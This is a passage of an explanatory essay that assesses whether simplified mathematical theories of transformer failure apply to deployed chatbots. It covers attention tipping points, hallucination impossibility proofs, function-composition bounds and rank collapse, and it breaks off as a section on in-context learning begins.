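# Judging whether simplified mathematical theories of transformer failure apply to deployed language models

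## How attention works and what simplified theories leave out

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on transformers, a kind of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A working model of this kind has billions of adjustable numbers, far too many for anyone to solve it on paper. Researchers who want to prove something about its failures therefore often study a much simpler system, called a simplified theory or toy model, and offer the result as an account of the real one. In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), the physicists Johnson and Huo exactly solved a single attention head, one small component of a transformer. They derived a formula for its tipping point, the number of acceptable outputs it produces before it switches to wrong or dangerous ones. They wrote that versions of the formula would help policymakers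 and the public discuss AI as a counsellor or medical adviser. The question is whether the formula also holds for the chatbots people use.

A simplified theory of transformer failure can be mathematically correct and still not apply to a deployed model, meaning a language model in actual use, with its training, its reasoning text and the software around it. Whether the theory applies depends on what an attention head does, what surrounds the head in the deployed model, and which of those surroundings the theory leaves out.

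### One attention head, by hand

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list has 201,088 entries for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Each token has a vector, a row of numbers learned during training. The dot product compares two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. It is large when two long vectors point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle between them is wider than a right angle.

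An attention head lets one position in the text take a weighted average of information from other positions. It computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve only for matching. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key measures how relevant the second is to the first. The value carries the content that goes into the average. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the whole operation as

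$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where Q, K and V stack up the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d_k is the number of entries in a key. For any pair of positions, the number inside the brackets is the attention score. The softmax function raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The division by √d_k keeps scores from growing with the length of the vectors; very large scores would leave training with almost no signal to learn from.

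Take the text "the cat slept" and compute the head's output at "slept". Suppose the query there is (1, 1, 0, 1), and the keys are (−1, −1, 0, 0) for "the", (1, 0, 0, 1) for "cat" and (0, 0, 1, 0) for "slept". The dot products are −2, 2 and 0. Keys have four entries, so the head divides by √4 = 2, and the scores are −1, 1 and 0. Raising e to those powers gives 0.37, 2.72 and 1, which total 4.09, so the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is

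0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 1) = (0.33, 0.91).

The result is mostly "cat", with a little of the other two. Every weight is above zero and the total is fixed, so each added token reduces the weight on the others. The resulting fall in the weight on relevant text is called attention dilution, and it is central to Johnson and Huo's explanation of tipping.

### From one head to a deployed model

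Before matching tokens, the head in a trained model multiplies their vectors by learned projection matrices, one each for queries, keys and values, so training determines what counts as a match. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight such heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own matrices, and combined their outputs through another learned matrix. They used several heads because a single head's averaging hinders it from drawing different kinds of information from different positions at once, which is directly relevant to theories that model only one head.

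Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. After the attention heads have added theirs, a network usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) takes the vector at each position, multiplies it by a learned matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies again. The MLP moves no information between positions, but it holds most of the parameters. In gpt-oss-120b, the MLPs hold 114.7 billion of the 116.8 billion parameters and attention holds 0.96 billion. Only a few of the MLPs run for any one token, so attention makes up about a fifth of the parameters in use.

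Before a layer uses a vector, layer normalisation rescales it to a standard size. The usual version subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Leaving the learned part aside, (1, 3) and (10, 30) both come out as (−1, 1), so the next computation cannot tell which of the two was longer. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, write one layer, in the arrangement that gpt-oss shares with the older GPT-2, as two steps:

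$$X' = X + \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{N}_1(X)), \qquad \mathcal{L}(X) = X' + \mathcal{F}(\mathcal{N}_2(X'))$$

Here X is the residual stream, A is the combined attention heads, F is the MLP, and the two Ns are layer normalisations. The "X +" at the start of the first step is the residual connection, also called the skip connection.

The computation described so far does not depend on word order. Swapping "the" and "cat" in the example would leave the output at "slept" unchanged. Position encoding adds information about order. The original transformer added a pattern of sines and cosines to each token's vector, while many current models instead rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. A mask also sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, so the output at each token is unaffected by the text after it.

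gpt-oss-120b stacks 36 layers of 64 heads each, for a total of 2,304 heads. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), built to run on consumer hardware, has 52 layers of 32 heads, or 1,664 in total. Many of these heads do not cover the whole text. Half the layers of gpt-oss attend only within a window of 128 tokens, and most of Muse Glimmer's layers attend within a window of 2,048.

OpenAI also changed the softmax in gpt-oss, giving each head a learned extra term in the denominator so that it can attend to nothing. If that term were 2.72 in the three-token example, the total would rise from 4.09 to 6.80 and the weights would fall to 0.05, 0.40 and 0.15, which add up to 0.60. Johnson and Huo attribute the thinning of attention to weights that always add up to one, which is not the case with this softmax. Their tipping point would remain after this particular change, though, because it depends on whether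 the head's output has the larger dot product with the good token or with the bad one, and the extra term shrinks both dot products by the same factor.

After the last layer, a learned matrix and a softmax turn the final vector into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the whole network again, so a 500-token answer takes 500 runs.

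A deployed model adds four things to this machinery:

- Post-training is further training, on examples and rewards, towards the answers that the developer wants, refusals included.
- Reasoning text is working that the model writes before its answer, and every later token can draw on it.
- Tools let the model search the web or run code and then read the result.
- The surrounding software supplies standing instructions, screens what goes in and out, and edits the conversation.

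Editing the context matters for any theory that counts outputs. OpenAI tells developers to delete the reasoning from earlier turns, so the attention heads don't average over all the text the model has produced.

### What theorists take away, and why

*Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, gives two reasons why the full system is hard to analyse. Parameter counts reach the trillions and the number of possible texts is even larger, and large models show behaviour that smaller ones do not. The size of the system is a good reason to simplify, but simplified theories need care because a small model will not show failures that appear only at scale.

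Johnson and Huo analyze a single attention head with no position encoding, whose query and key matrices leave every vector unchanged. They reason as physicists do about solids, where properties such as transparency emerge from what happens at the scale of atoms. They argue that a transition inside one head will still occur in a large model, and that the links between heads could amplify it, as when one person in a chain falls off a cliff and drags the others along. Their entire extension to chatbots depends on this step, and an analogy is not enough to establish it, because the other heads and layers might just as well cancel the transition.

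In a follow-up, *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, Johnson and Huo (2025) called the head the AI's "atom" and suggested that a science of tipping need not account for every detail of the layers. Their later papers restore some of that detail. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) begins with an equation for the full residual stream, then approximates it as one "effective head". *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) keeps many layers and the residual stream, but its derivation still omits layer normalisation, the MLP, position encoding and the learned matrices. Huo and Johnson now write of the one-head version's "massive over-simplifications", while noting that legal commentators have taken it up.

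The earlier single-head formula describes one layer with no residual connection, or skip. With skip connections, information can pass through each layer either unchanged or mixed by attention. Huo and Johnson count 2^ℓ routes through ℓ layers even with only one head in each, which is about 69 billion routes for 36 layers. Without skip connections there is only one route, so its formula can fit on one line.

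Many theories keep the weighted average but replace the softmax with a different rule for computing the weights. The example above shows how much this choice matters.

| Rule | Weight on "the" | Weight on "cat" | Weight on "slept" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | (0.33, 0.91) |
| Hard attention | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| Uniform attention | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | (0.67, 0.67) |
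| Linearised attention | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | (−0.33, 0.33) |

Hard attention puts all the weight on the highest score. (When scores tie, some versions pick the first and others share the weight equally.) This reduces the computation to discrete choices, which theorists can analyze using logic and automata theory. Most of this work concerns expressivity, meaning whether some setting of a network's weights could perform a task, regardless of whether training would find it. A softmax head can come close to hard attention by learning large scores. Multiplying the three scores in the example by five gives "cat" 0.993 of the weight. But *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), itself a study of hard attention, notes that the approximation holds for a fixed length of text and breaks down for longer ones. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*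 (2023) states that its results do not apply to softmax transformers. Uniform attention has the opposite limitation, since it can count and average but cannot pick out "cat" based on what the word is.

Linearised attention drops the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights, here divided by the number of tokens. The weights can then be negative and need not add up to one; in the table they add up to zero. *Transformers are RNNs* (2020) proposed it so that the computation needed to generate text would grow in proportion to the text's length instead of the square of its length. Theorists adopted it because it makes the mathematics tractable. Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*, also removed the MLP and trained three layers of what remained on small regression problems. This small model reproduced several known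 oddities of training full transformers, including the large advantage of the Adam training method over plain gradient descent. The result is good evidence about training, but it doesn't show what a finished chatbot will say. Linearised attention also learned much faster than softmax attention on the same regression task, so the two are not interchangeable even there.

Some models in use have variants of linearised attention. *ArchSpace* (2026) records that the Qwen3.5 design repeats a four-layer block, with three layers of one such variant, Gated DeltaNet, followed by one layer of full attention. A theorem about linearised attention may therefore describe part of a real model more closely than its author intended, though Gated DeltaNet has learned gates that plain linearised attention lacks.

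**Infinite length.** Many theorems hold only as the input grows without bound, though no model reads endless text. Strobl and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that a maximum length would make every formal language finite, erasing the distinctions between easy and hard problems, and that the practical maximum keeps rising. They also point to a case where the theory seems to apply at modest lengths, in which transformers failed to learn to tell whether a string of 2 to 50 binary digits contains an even number of ones. Assuming unbounded length also affects arithmetic. If each number has a fixed number of bits, the weights in a uniform average over a long enough input all round down to zero, so theorists commonly let precision grow with length, which real hardware does not do.

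Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. Three assume hard attention, one assumes uniform averaging, one treats attention as messages between machines, and only two model the softmax. When they trained small transformers on the relevant tasks, a theory's predictions tended to fail where success depended on a feature it had left out.

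The first step in judging a simplified theory is to write down exactly what it predicts and ask whether the omitted parts could change the result. The second is to redo the algebra and statistics, and to calculate what any limit implies numerically for texts of realistic length. The next step is to test the proposed cause inside a model and the predicted failure in systems that people use. Formulas fitted to error rates need a separate check. The last step is to compare the theory with rival theories and simple guesses.

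## Stating exactly what a theory predicts

"Hallucination is inevitable" and "transformers cannot compose functions" are headlines, and nobody can test them as they stand. They leave open which models fail, on which inputs and how often. To turn such a headline into a statement that could be false, the reader should write down five things:

1. The class of systems that the proof or experiment covers, such as one attention layer or every possible computer program.
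2. The quantifiers, meaning words like "some" and "every". A model that fails on some input may succeed on nearly all the others, and training may never find the weights that could perform a task.
3. Any limit, such as text of unlimited length.
4. The measured quantity that counts as failure. A wrong answer and a refusal to answer are different things.
5. The range of models to which the author applies the result.

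The proof often covers a far narrower class of models than the theory is claimed to describe. For example, Johnson and Huo extend their conclusions from a single attention head to ChatGPT.

### Kinds of claim and the evidence they need

An impossibility theorem states that no system in some class can do a certain task. The proof establishes this without experiments. To apply the theorem to a deployed model, the reader has to check whether the model belongs to the class and whether anyone gives it the task at a size where the theorem applies.

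An asymptotic result, such as the theorem that attention thins out in ever longer texts, describes what happens as some quantity grows without limit. It is compatible with any behaviour on texts of ordinary length, so it makes no prediction about them until someone works out the length at which the effect reaches a given size.

A proposed mechanism is a process inside the model that is claimed to cause a failure. Mathematics can show that the process would produce the failure, but showing that it does so in a real model requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to that part of the model.

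A fitted law is a formula whose constants come from data. Gan and colleagues describe "data mixing laws", which predict a model's error from the proportions of web text, books and code in its training data, using constants fitted on small training runs. Such a law has to predict cases not used to fit it, especially larger models, and even if it does, it does not identify a cause.

People who confuse these kinds of claim offer the wrong evidence. In *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) survey impossibility theorems and cite low benchmark scores beside them. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was then 29.2%, and they attribute this to the intrinsic difficulty of discrete reasoning. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised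 version by September 2026. The theorems are still true, but the low score was never evidence for them because it measured what particular products could do at the time.

The survey also overstates one of its theorems. It places fixed-depth transformers that answer without writing out intermediate steps in TC⁰, a class of shallow circuits, and lists multi-digit addition among the tasks they therefore cannot do. But TC⁰ includes the addition of two numbers, so the theorem does not rule it out.

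### The diagonal argument

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible falsehood. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives the word a broader formal meaning. The paper assumes a truth function that assigns one correct answer to every possible question, and it counts any computer program that always finishes with an output as a language model. The model hallucinates if it gets at least one question wrong at every stage of its training.

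Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Number all the models in some list, counting each stage of training as a separate model. Number all the questions too, and write every model's answer to every question in a table. Then go down the diagonal and define the truth as the opposite of what stands there:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
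|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | yes | no |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | no |
| Model 2 | no | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

Model 0 is wrong on question 0, model 1 on question 1, and so on through the list, however long it is. The argument doesn't depend on attention, training data or prompts, so it applies to every architecture.

The order of the quantifiers matters here because the proof starts with the models and then constructs a truth that contradicts them. In the version that covers any computable model, the truth can be different for each model. Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to real chatbots because their formal world is part of the real one. That argument is insufficient, since the constructed truth may not concern anything that people ask about. Their list of real problems that no program, or no fast program, can solve gives better support. One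 example is deciding whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another.

The table also shows why the argument does not establish how often models err. Each model makes one error, but the proof would be just as valid if each made a thousand. Xu and colleagues anticipate the objection that one error is negligible, and prove a second theorem in which every model errs on infinitely many questions. They choose a correct answer to question *i* that differs from the answers of models 0 to *i*, so model *k* is wrong on every question from *k* onwards.

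A model can err on infinitely many questions and still err very rarely in use. Suppose users ask question 0 half the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, and each later question half as often as the one before. Model 0 is wrong every time, while the errors that the theorem guarantees for model 20 come up about once in a million questions. Both models err on infinitely many questions, so the theorem does not distinguish a useless model from an excellent one.

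Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, nevertheless conclude from infinitely many errors that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". Their proof of the infinite case also has a mistake. To choose which model to contradict on question *k*, they take the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1. That remainder is always *k*, so the proof establishes only one error per model, as in the table above. The theorem is still true, and the construction by Xu and colleagues proves it. Mohsin and colleagues add a sound argument from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no program can solve in every case. If a model got only finitely many of these questions wrong, one could correct it with a finite list of exceptions and so solve the problem. This argument also shows that the errors are infinite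 in number, but not how often a user meets one.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that enough correct training data can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes, even though the set of possible errors remains infinite. They conclude that where hallucination is a practical problem, the fault lies in the data or the algorithm. But their theorem doesn't show that a practical cure exists, because the method in the proof only memorises answers. For questions of up to 20 characters in a 27-character alphabet, their formula puts the training set at more than 10³⁰ examples.

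A theory's prediction also depends on what it counts as failure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a system that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their general theorem does not apply to models with outside sources of knowledge. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, works out what remains of the impossibility result when a system may abstain. No program that always finishes can say yes to every arithmetic statement provable from the usual axioms and no to every refutable one, so one that makes no errors must sometimes abstain on a question that has a settled answer. Imamura states that this worst-case theorem does not estimate hallucination rates.

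Kalai and colleagues do derive a rate. They consider arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, and a base model, meaning one that has not yet had post-training. Its error rate is at least

$$s - \delta - \frac{2}{w} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

with 99% probability. Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the guaranteed rate is about 8% for a million examples and 19% for a billion, less δ. One could measure all of these quantities and find the prediction false. But the range is narrow. Post-training can make δ large, and Kalai and colleagues themselves write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

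Newer theories also derive rates, but their conditions need the same scrutiny. *Innovation* (2026) ties the rate to how much probability a model gives to statements beyond its training data. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves a minimum rate when an adversary decides which outputs are false after the model has produced them. That condition doesn't hold when someone asks for a train time, because the correct answer doesn't depend on what the model says.

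### Function composition in one attention layer

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied a more concrete failure. A prompt lists everyone's mother ("the mother of John is Helen") and everyone's profession ("Helen is a doctor"), then asks for the profession of John's mother. To answer, the model has to compose two functions, applying the second to the result of the first. Their theorem states that a single attention layer cannot do this reliably if

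$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n$$

where H is the number of heads, p the number of bits in each number, and n the number of people, with as many possible professions as people. The theorem calls d the "embedding dimension", but in the definitions and the proof it is the length of the vector that each head puts out, which is usually much smaller.

The proof uses three imaginary people. Faye knows every profession, Grace knows every mother, and Xavier knows only that the question is about John. Faye and Grace may send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Faye doesn't know that John's mother is Helen, so her message has to cover everyone. There are nⁿ ways to assign n professions to n people, so identifying one takes n log₂ n bits.

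An attention layer is limited in the same way. The output of each head at the word "John" is a weighted average, and Faye's sentences contribute d numbers to its numerator and one to its denominator. With H heads and p bits per number, that makes H(d + 1)p bits. If this is less than n log₂ n, two different lists of professions produce the same message, and Xavier will be wrong about one of them.

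Each of the 64 heads in a layer of gpt-oss-120b outputs 64 numbers. The table shows the size at which the bound begins to apply to one layer of this kind, with the original 2017 transformer for comparison.

| Layer | H | d | p | Bits carried | Bound applies above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 8 | 64 | 16 | 8,320 | about 860 people |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64 | 64 | 16 | 66,560 | about 5,400 people |
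| gpt-oss-120b, finer precision | 64 | 64 | 32 | 133,120 | about 10,000 people |
| gpt-oss-120b, d read as the full embedding | 64 | 2,880 | 16 | 2,950,144 | about 170,000 people |

On the correct reading of d, the prompt would need about 10,800 sentences, or roughly 75,000 tokens. Some prompts are that long, so the one-layer bound is relevant at lengths used in practice. But the guaranteed error rate is close to zero just above the threshold, reaches 18% at twice the threshold, and never exceeds a third.

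These rates also assume that every assignment of professions is equally likely. Real facts are more patterned, so they take fewer bits to describe. With only 20 equally common professions, the same argument gives a threshold of about 15,400 people instead of 5,400.

The theorem therefore predicts that one layer of this size, whatever its weights, will answer some of these questions wrongly once the list has more than about 5,400 people with random professions. Peng and colleagues go further and propose composition as a root cause of hallucination in language models. They report anecdotal failures on much smaller lists and suspect that deeper models share the weakness, though they acknowledge that the result does not hold for multiple layers. The theorem also cannot explain why a chatbot fails on a list of ten people, because it does not rule out even a single layer succeeding on a list that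 short.

*Indexing* (Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia, 2026) shows that one small softmax layer can look up an item in a long list when the last token names the item. With two layers, the first can fetch a name, such as "Helen", and the second can look up that person's profession.

### The bound for several layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit on deeper transformers that does not rest on an unproven conjecture. Their task chains L functions together. As *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) points out, it is more complicated than ordinary composition, because the functions take two arguments. A transformer with L layers, in which each token sees only earlier ones, cannot perform the task when

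$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where n is now the length of the prompt. For two layers this means that n must be at least Hdp to the power 256. With the gpt-oss figures, Hdp is 65,536 and the prompt would need about 10¹²³³ tokens. The explicit construction in the proof is less extravagant and needs a little over 10⁶⁷⁰. For all 36 layers the exponent is 2¹⁴⁴. No prompt will ever come near these lengths.

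The theorem is still useful because it identifies depth as the limiting factor. A model with L + 1 layers can perform the task with very few parameters, and so can a single-layer model that writes out L intermediate steps. A deployed model has dozens of layers and usually writes reasoning text as well. If it gets a two-step question about somebody's mother wrong, something else must explain the error, perhaps what the model learned in training.

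An impossibility theorem for many layers need not involve such absurd sizes. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) studies state-space models, which read text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size. It shows that the product of precision and squared width must grow in proportion to N/L³, where N is the size of the problem and L is the number of layers. Anyone applying this result to a deployed model would first have to work out the proportionality constant.

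### What philosophers say about idealised models

The biologist Richard Levins faced a similar difficulty in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), because every model that ecologists could solve was false in some respect. He proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways and trusting the results they share. He called truth "the intersection of independent lies". The philosopher Michael Weisberg refined the idea in *Robustness Analysis* (2006). In Weisberg's account, agreement between models supports the claim that if a certain causal structure is present, a certain result follows, other things being equal. Researchers still have to check whether the real system has that structure.

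The composition bound passes this test in some respects and fails it in another. Kozachinskiy and colleagues report that later work proved the one-layer limit even for numbers of infinite precision, and that a related limit holds under hard attention. The result therefore does not depend on rounding or on one particular attention rule. But the models would also have to differ in the feature in dispute, which is the number of layers. They all have one layer, so their agreement is not evidence about a model with 36.

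*Understanding (with) Toy Models* (Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann, 2018) distinguishes toy models that belong to a well-confirmed theory from those that stand alone. The first kind can sometimes explain how a phenomenon actually comes about, while the second can at best explain how it could. Language models fit this distinction awkwardly because their equations are known exactly, but a simplified derivation from those equations shows how a chatbot actually fails only if the terms it drops make little difference. Until someone has shown this for the single-head tipping formula, the formula explains only how tipping could happen.

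Theorists who prove impossibility results have a good reply to the charge of oversimplifying. Peng and colleagues make no assumption about the weights, so their bound holds for any amount of data and any method of training, which no experiment on existing models could establish. Chen and colleagues let the network between attention layers compute any function, so their bound covers transformers with residual connections, layer normalisation and position encoding. Such bounds are also conservative. Peng and colleagues note that their proof lets the message senders, Faye and Grace, encode their messages in any way, while a real attention head can only send weighted sums, so real layers may well fail at smaller sizes than the theorem requires. By contrast, a proof that some setting of the weights succeeds doesn't show that a trained model will succeed, because training may not find that setting.

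The reply holds only for models the theorem covers, and the one-layer theorem does not cover models that write out their reasoning. Peng and colleagues address this with a further bound on the number of reasoning steps a single layer needs for a long chain of compositions. Their proof uses a chain of √(n/Hdp)/100 compositions. With the gpt-oss figures, the chain reaches a length of one only when n is about 655 million.

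## Checking whether the omitted parts change the result

An omission matters only if putting the part back changes the result. The composition bound that Peng and colleagues proved, for example, no longer holds when one layer is added. Most simplified theories omit far more than a layer, but that alone does not refute them.

The reader first lists everything the derivation removed and, for each item, finds the step of the proof that relies on its absence. The reader then restores that part alone, first in an example small enough to calculate by hand and then in a real network. Restoring parts one at a time shows which of them is responsible for a change, which can't be determined by restoring them all at once. Because parts can also interact, a failure that persists through every separate restoration must still be tested in the complete model.

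### Rank collapse

The rank of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions among them. In rank collapse, the vectors at all positions of a text converge on a single direction, so they no longer distinguish one token from another. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that attention alone causes this. Their network had many layers and heads, learned matrices and a softmax, but no residual connections, MLPs or layer normalisation.

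An example with two tokens shows the mechanism. Each token is a single number, 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second, and the query, key and value matrices leave numbers unchanged. The first token has a score of 0.25 with itself and −0.25 with the other, so the softmax gives weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Its new value is 0.62 × 0.5 − 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.12, and by symmetry the other token becomes −0.12. The values are ±0.0018 after the second layer and ±0.000000006 after the third.

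Each of these numbers is roughly the cube of the one before. The softmax ignores whatever all the scores in a row have in common, so only the product of the two tokens' deviations from their average affects the weights. That product supplies two small factors. The values being averaged differ by a small amount too, which supplies the third. For a network of L layers with H heads each, Dong and colleagues proved

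$$\|\text{res}(X_L)\| \le \left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} \|\text{res}(X_0)\|^{3^L}$$

where res is what remains of the token vectors after subtracting the one vector closest to them all, β limits the size of the learned matrices, and d is the number of entries in a key. The exponent triples with every layer, which is why they call the convergence doubly exponential. The bound guarantees collapse, for inputs that start close enough together, when 4βH is less than √d. With 64 heads and keys of 64 entries, as in gpt-oss-120b, β would have to be below about 0.03. Dong and colleagues saw collapse well outside the guaranteed range, so the bound understates the problem in networks made only of attention.

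**Residual connections.** Restoring these in the two-token example means adding each layer's output to the old value. The tokens then move apart, from ±0.5 to ±0.62, ±0.85 and ±1.38. Residual connections also create a path that bypasses every head. Dong and colleagues used this path to show that infinitely many settings of the weights avoid collapse at any depth. One such setting makes every value matrix zero, which would not give a useful network, and they left a general lower bound as an open problem. Their proof therefore shows that collapse is avoidable, but the evidence that trained models do avoid it comes from experiment. In pretrained BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the token vectors collapsed rapidly once the researchers removed the residual connections.

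In *Force without transmission*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) trained small language models of 12 and 24 layers, with 9 to 11 million parameters, and multiplied the residual connection by a factor that they gradually lowered from 1 to 0.02. Collapse set in only when the factor reached 0.02 to 0.03. The theorem describes networks with a factor of zero, and these networks behaved quite differently even at a factor of 0.1.

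Recovery took a much larger factor. Raising the factor again restored the rank in all 18 collapsed networks, but only at 0.25 or above, and in the deeper networks only at about 1. Measuring only the rank would also have missed that the prediction error stayed above that of a healthy network. In the 42 networks whose rank recovered after Hofmann and Mäder restored the connection at various speeds and strengths, the error was higher by 0.21 to 0.56 nats (the unit of error when it is calculated with natural logarithms of probabilities).

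Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, proves a more general theorem: for almost every input that lacks full rank, attention plus a residual connection increases the rank, even without an MLP. Cirrincione presents this as a correction to Dong and colleagues, claiming that they relied on the MLP, but they had called residual connections crucial. The theorem is also weaker than it looks. Exact rank counts even very faint directions, so vectors that differ only in the ninth decimal place can have full rank and still be useless to the next layer.

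**MLPs.** Adding an MLP after each attention layer changes the bound only slightly, by a factor for how strongly the MLP can stretch the differences between its inputs. The more it can stretch them, the weaker the guarantee of collapse, but a weaker guarantee does not prove that collapse is slower. When Dong and colleagues trained a single layer to trace two arcs of a circle and then applied it repeatedly, adding an MLP did stop or greatly slow the collapse. When they removed the residual connections from pretrained models, the MLPs did not seem to help. They warn against concluding much from this, since those MLPs were receiving inputs unlike any in their training. The same problem affects any experiment that removes a part from a trained network, because the remaining parts were trained to work with it. Retraining the network without the part is a fairer test.

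The original proof needs every token to attend to every other, but chatbots use a mask that limits each token to itself and earlier text. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) proves that attention alone still collapses exponentially whenever all tokens can attend, directly or indirectly, to some common token. In a chatbot that is the first token, which attends only to itself while every later token keeps mixing some of it in. Limiting attention to a local window slows the collapse because the common token's influence must pass through several layers to reach distant tokens. If all 36 layers of gpt-oss-120b had windows of 128 tokens, the first token could influence only about the next 4,600. But half of its layers cover the whole text, so windows alone would not protect the model from collapse.

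**Layer normalisation.** Dong and colleagues argued that normalisation plays no role because multiplying by a matrix cannot raise the rank. Wu and colleagues refuted this with an example of two tokens under a causal mask. Suppose the first token is (0, 1), the second is (−0.5, −0.87) and attends equally to both, and the value matrix turns (a, b) into (a, 2a + b). The first token never changes. The second becomes (−0.25, −0.43), which has the same direction but half the length. Without normalisation, the second token converges to (0, 1) over further layers, so the two tokens become identical. Normalisation restores the second token's length after each layer, which keeps the two 150 degrees apart at every depth.

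Whether collapse occurs with normalisation depends on the value matrices. Wu and colleagues also proved that if these matrices only rotate or reflect vectors, collapse still occurs. Cirrincione showed that, under mild conditions, a single normalisation leaves the rank unchanged. That result is compatible with both findings, because normalisation acts here by changing what many successive layers do.

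The position of the normalisation also matters. The original transformer normalised the residual stream after each addition to it. Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, note that GPT and Llama models instead normalise only the copy that goes into each layer. The residual stream can then grow, so each new addition turns it by a smaller angle. In their equations, going from 10 to 20 layers shrinks the remaining difference in direction between tokens by a factor of about 500 million in the original design and four in the newer one. Their model has no MLP, and its query, key and value matrices leave vectors unchanged, so only the contrast between the two rates is likely to carry over to a trained model.

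In *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the original arrangement in complete 48-layer models with about 180 million parameters. One model trained stably for 40,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0006 but collapsed after about 2,600 steps at 0.0008. They also confirmed the proposed cause in untrained networks, where subtracting the plain average over earlier tokens from the attention weights removed most of the growth in similarity. They argue that the model fails to recover because the residual stream grows, which makes the normalisation shrink the training signal on its way back to the early layers. In the newer arrangement, part of that signal bypasses the normalisation.

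A milder effect remains in complete models. Wu and colleagues measured four pretrained models (BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT) and found that the token vectors kept full rank but became more alike from layer to layer. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) reports clusters of similar directions in the deeper layers of a 24-layer model with MLPs and layer normalisation. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) describes partial collapse, with many but not all tokens aligned. Tokens can move apart and still become more alike, as the two-token example shows. With a residual connection and starting values of 1.5 and 0.5, one layer widens the gap from 1 to 1.2 but raises the average from 1 to 2.2, so the gap falls from 100% of the average to 54%.

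Full collapse would be obvious in a deployed model. Wang and colleagues found that collapsed models do about as well as one that ignores context and predicts each token by its overall frequency, and Hofmann and Mäder's collapsed networks performed at the same level. A chatbot that writes coherent sentences has therefore not collapsed. Dong and colleagues' theorem is a good explanation of why transformers need residual connections, and it helps explain why some training runs fail, but it does not explain why a working chatbot gets a question wrong.

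### Linearised attention and learning from examples

A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. According to one theory, the model does this by gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts numbers in the direction that reduces the error. The adjustment would happen inside the network while it reads the prompt.

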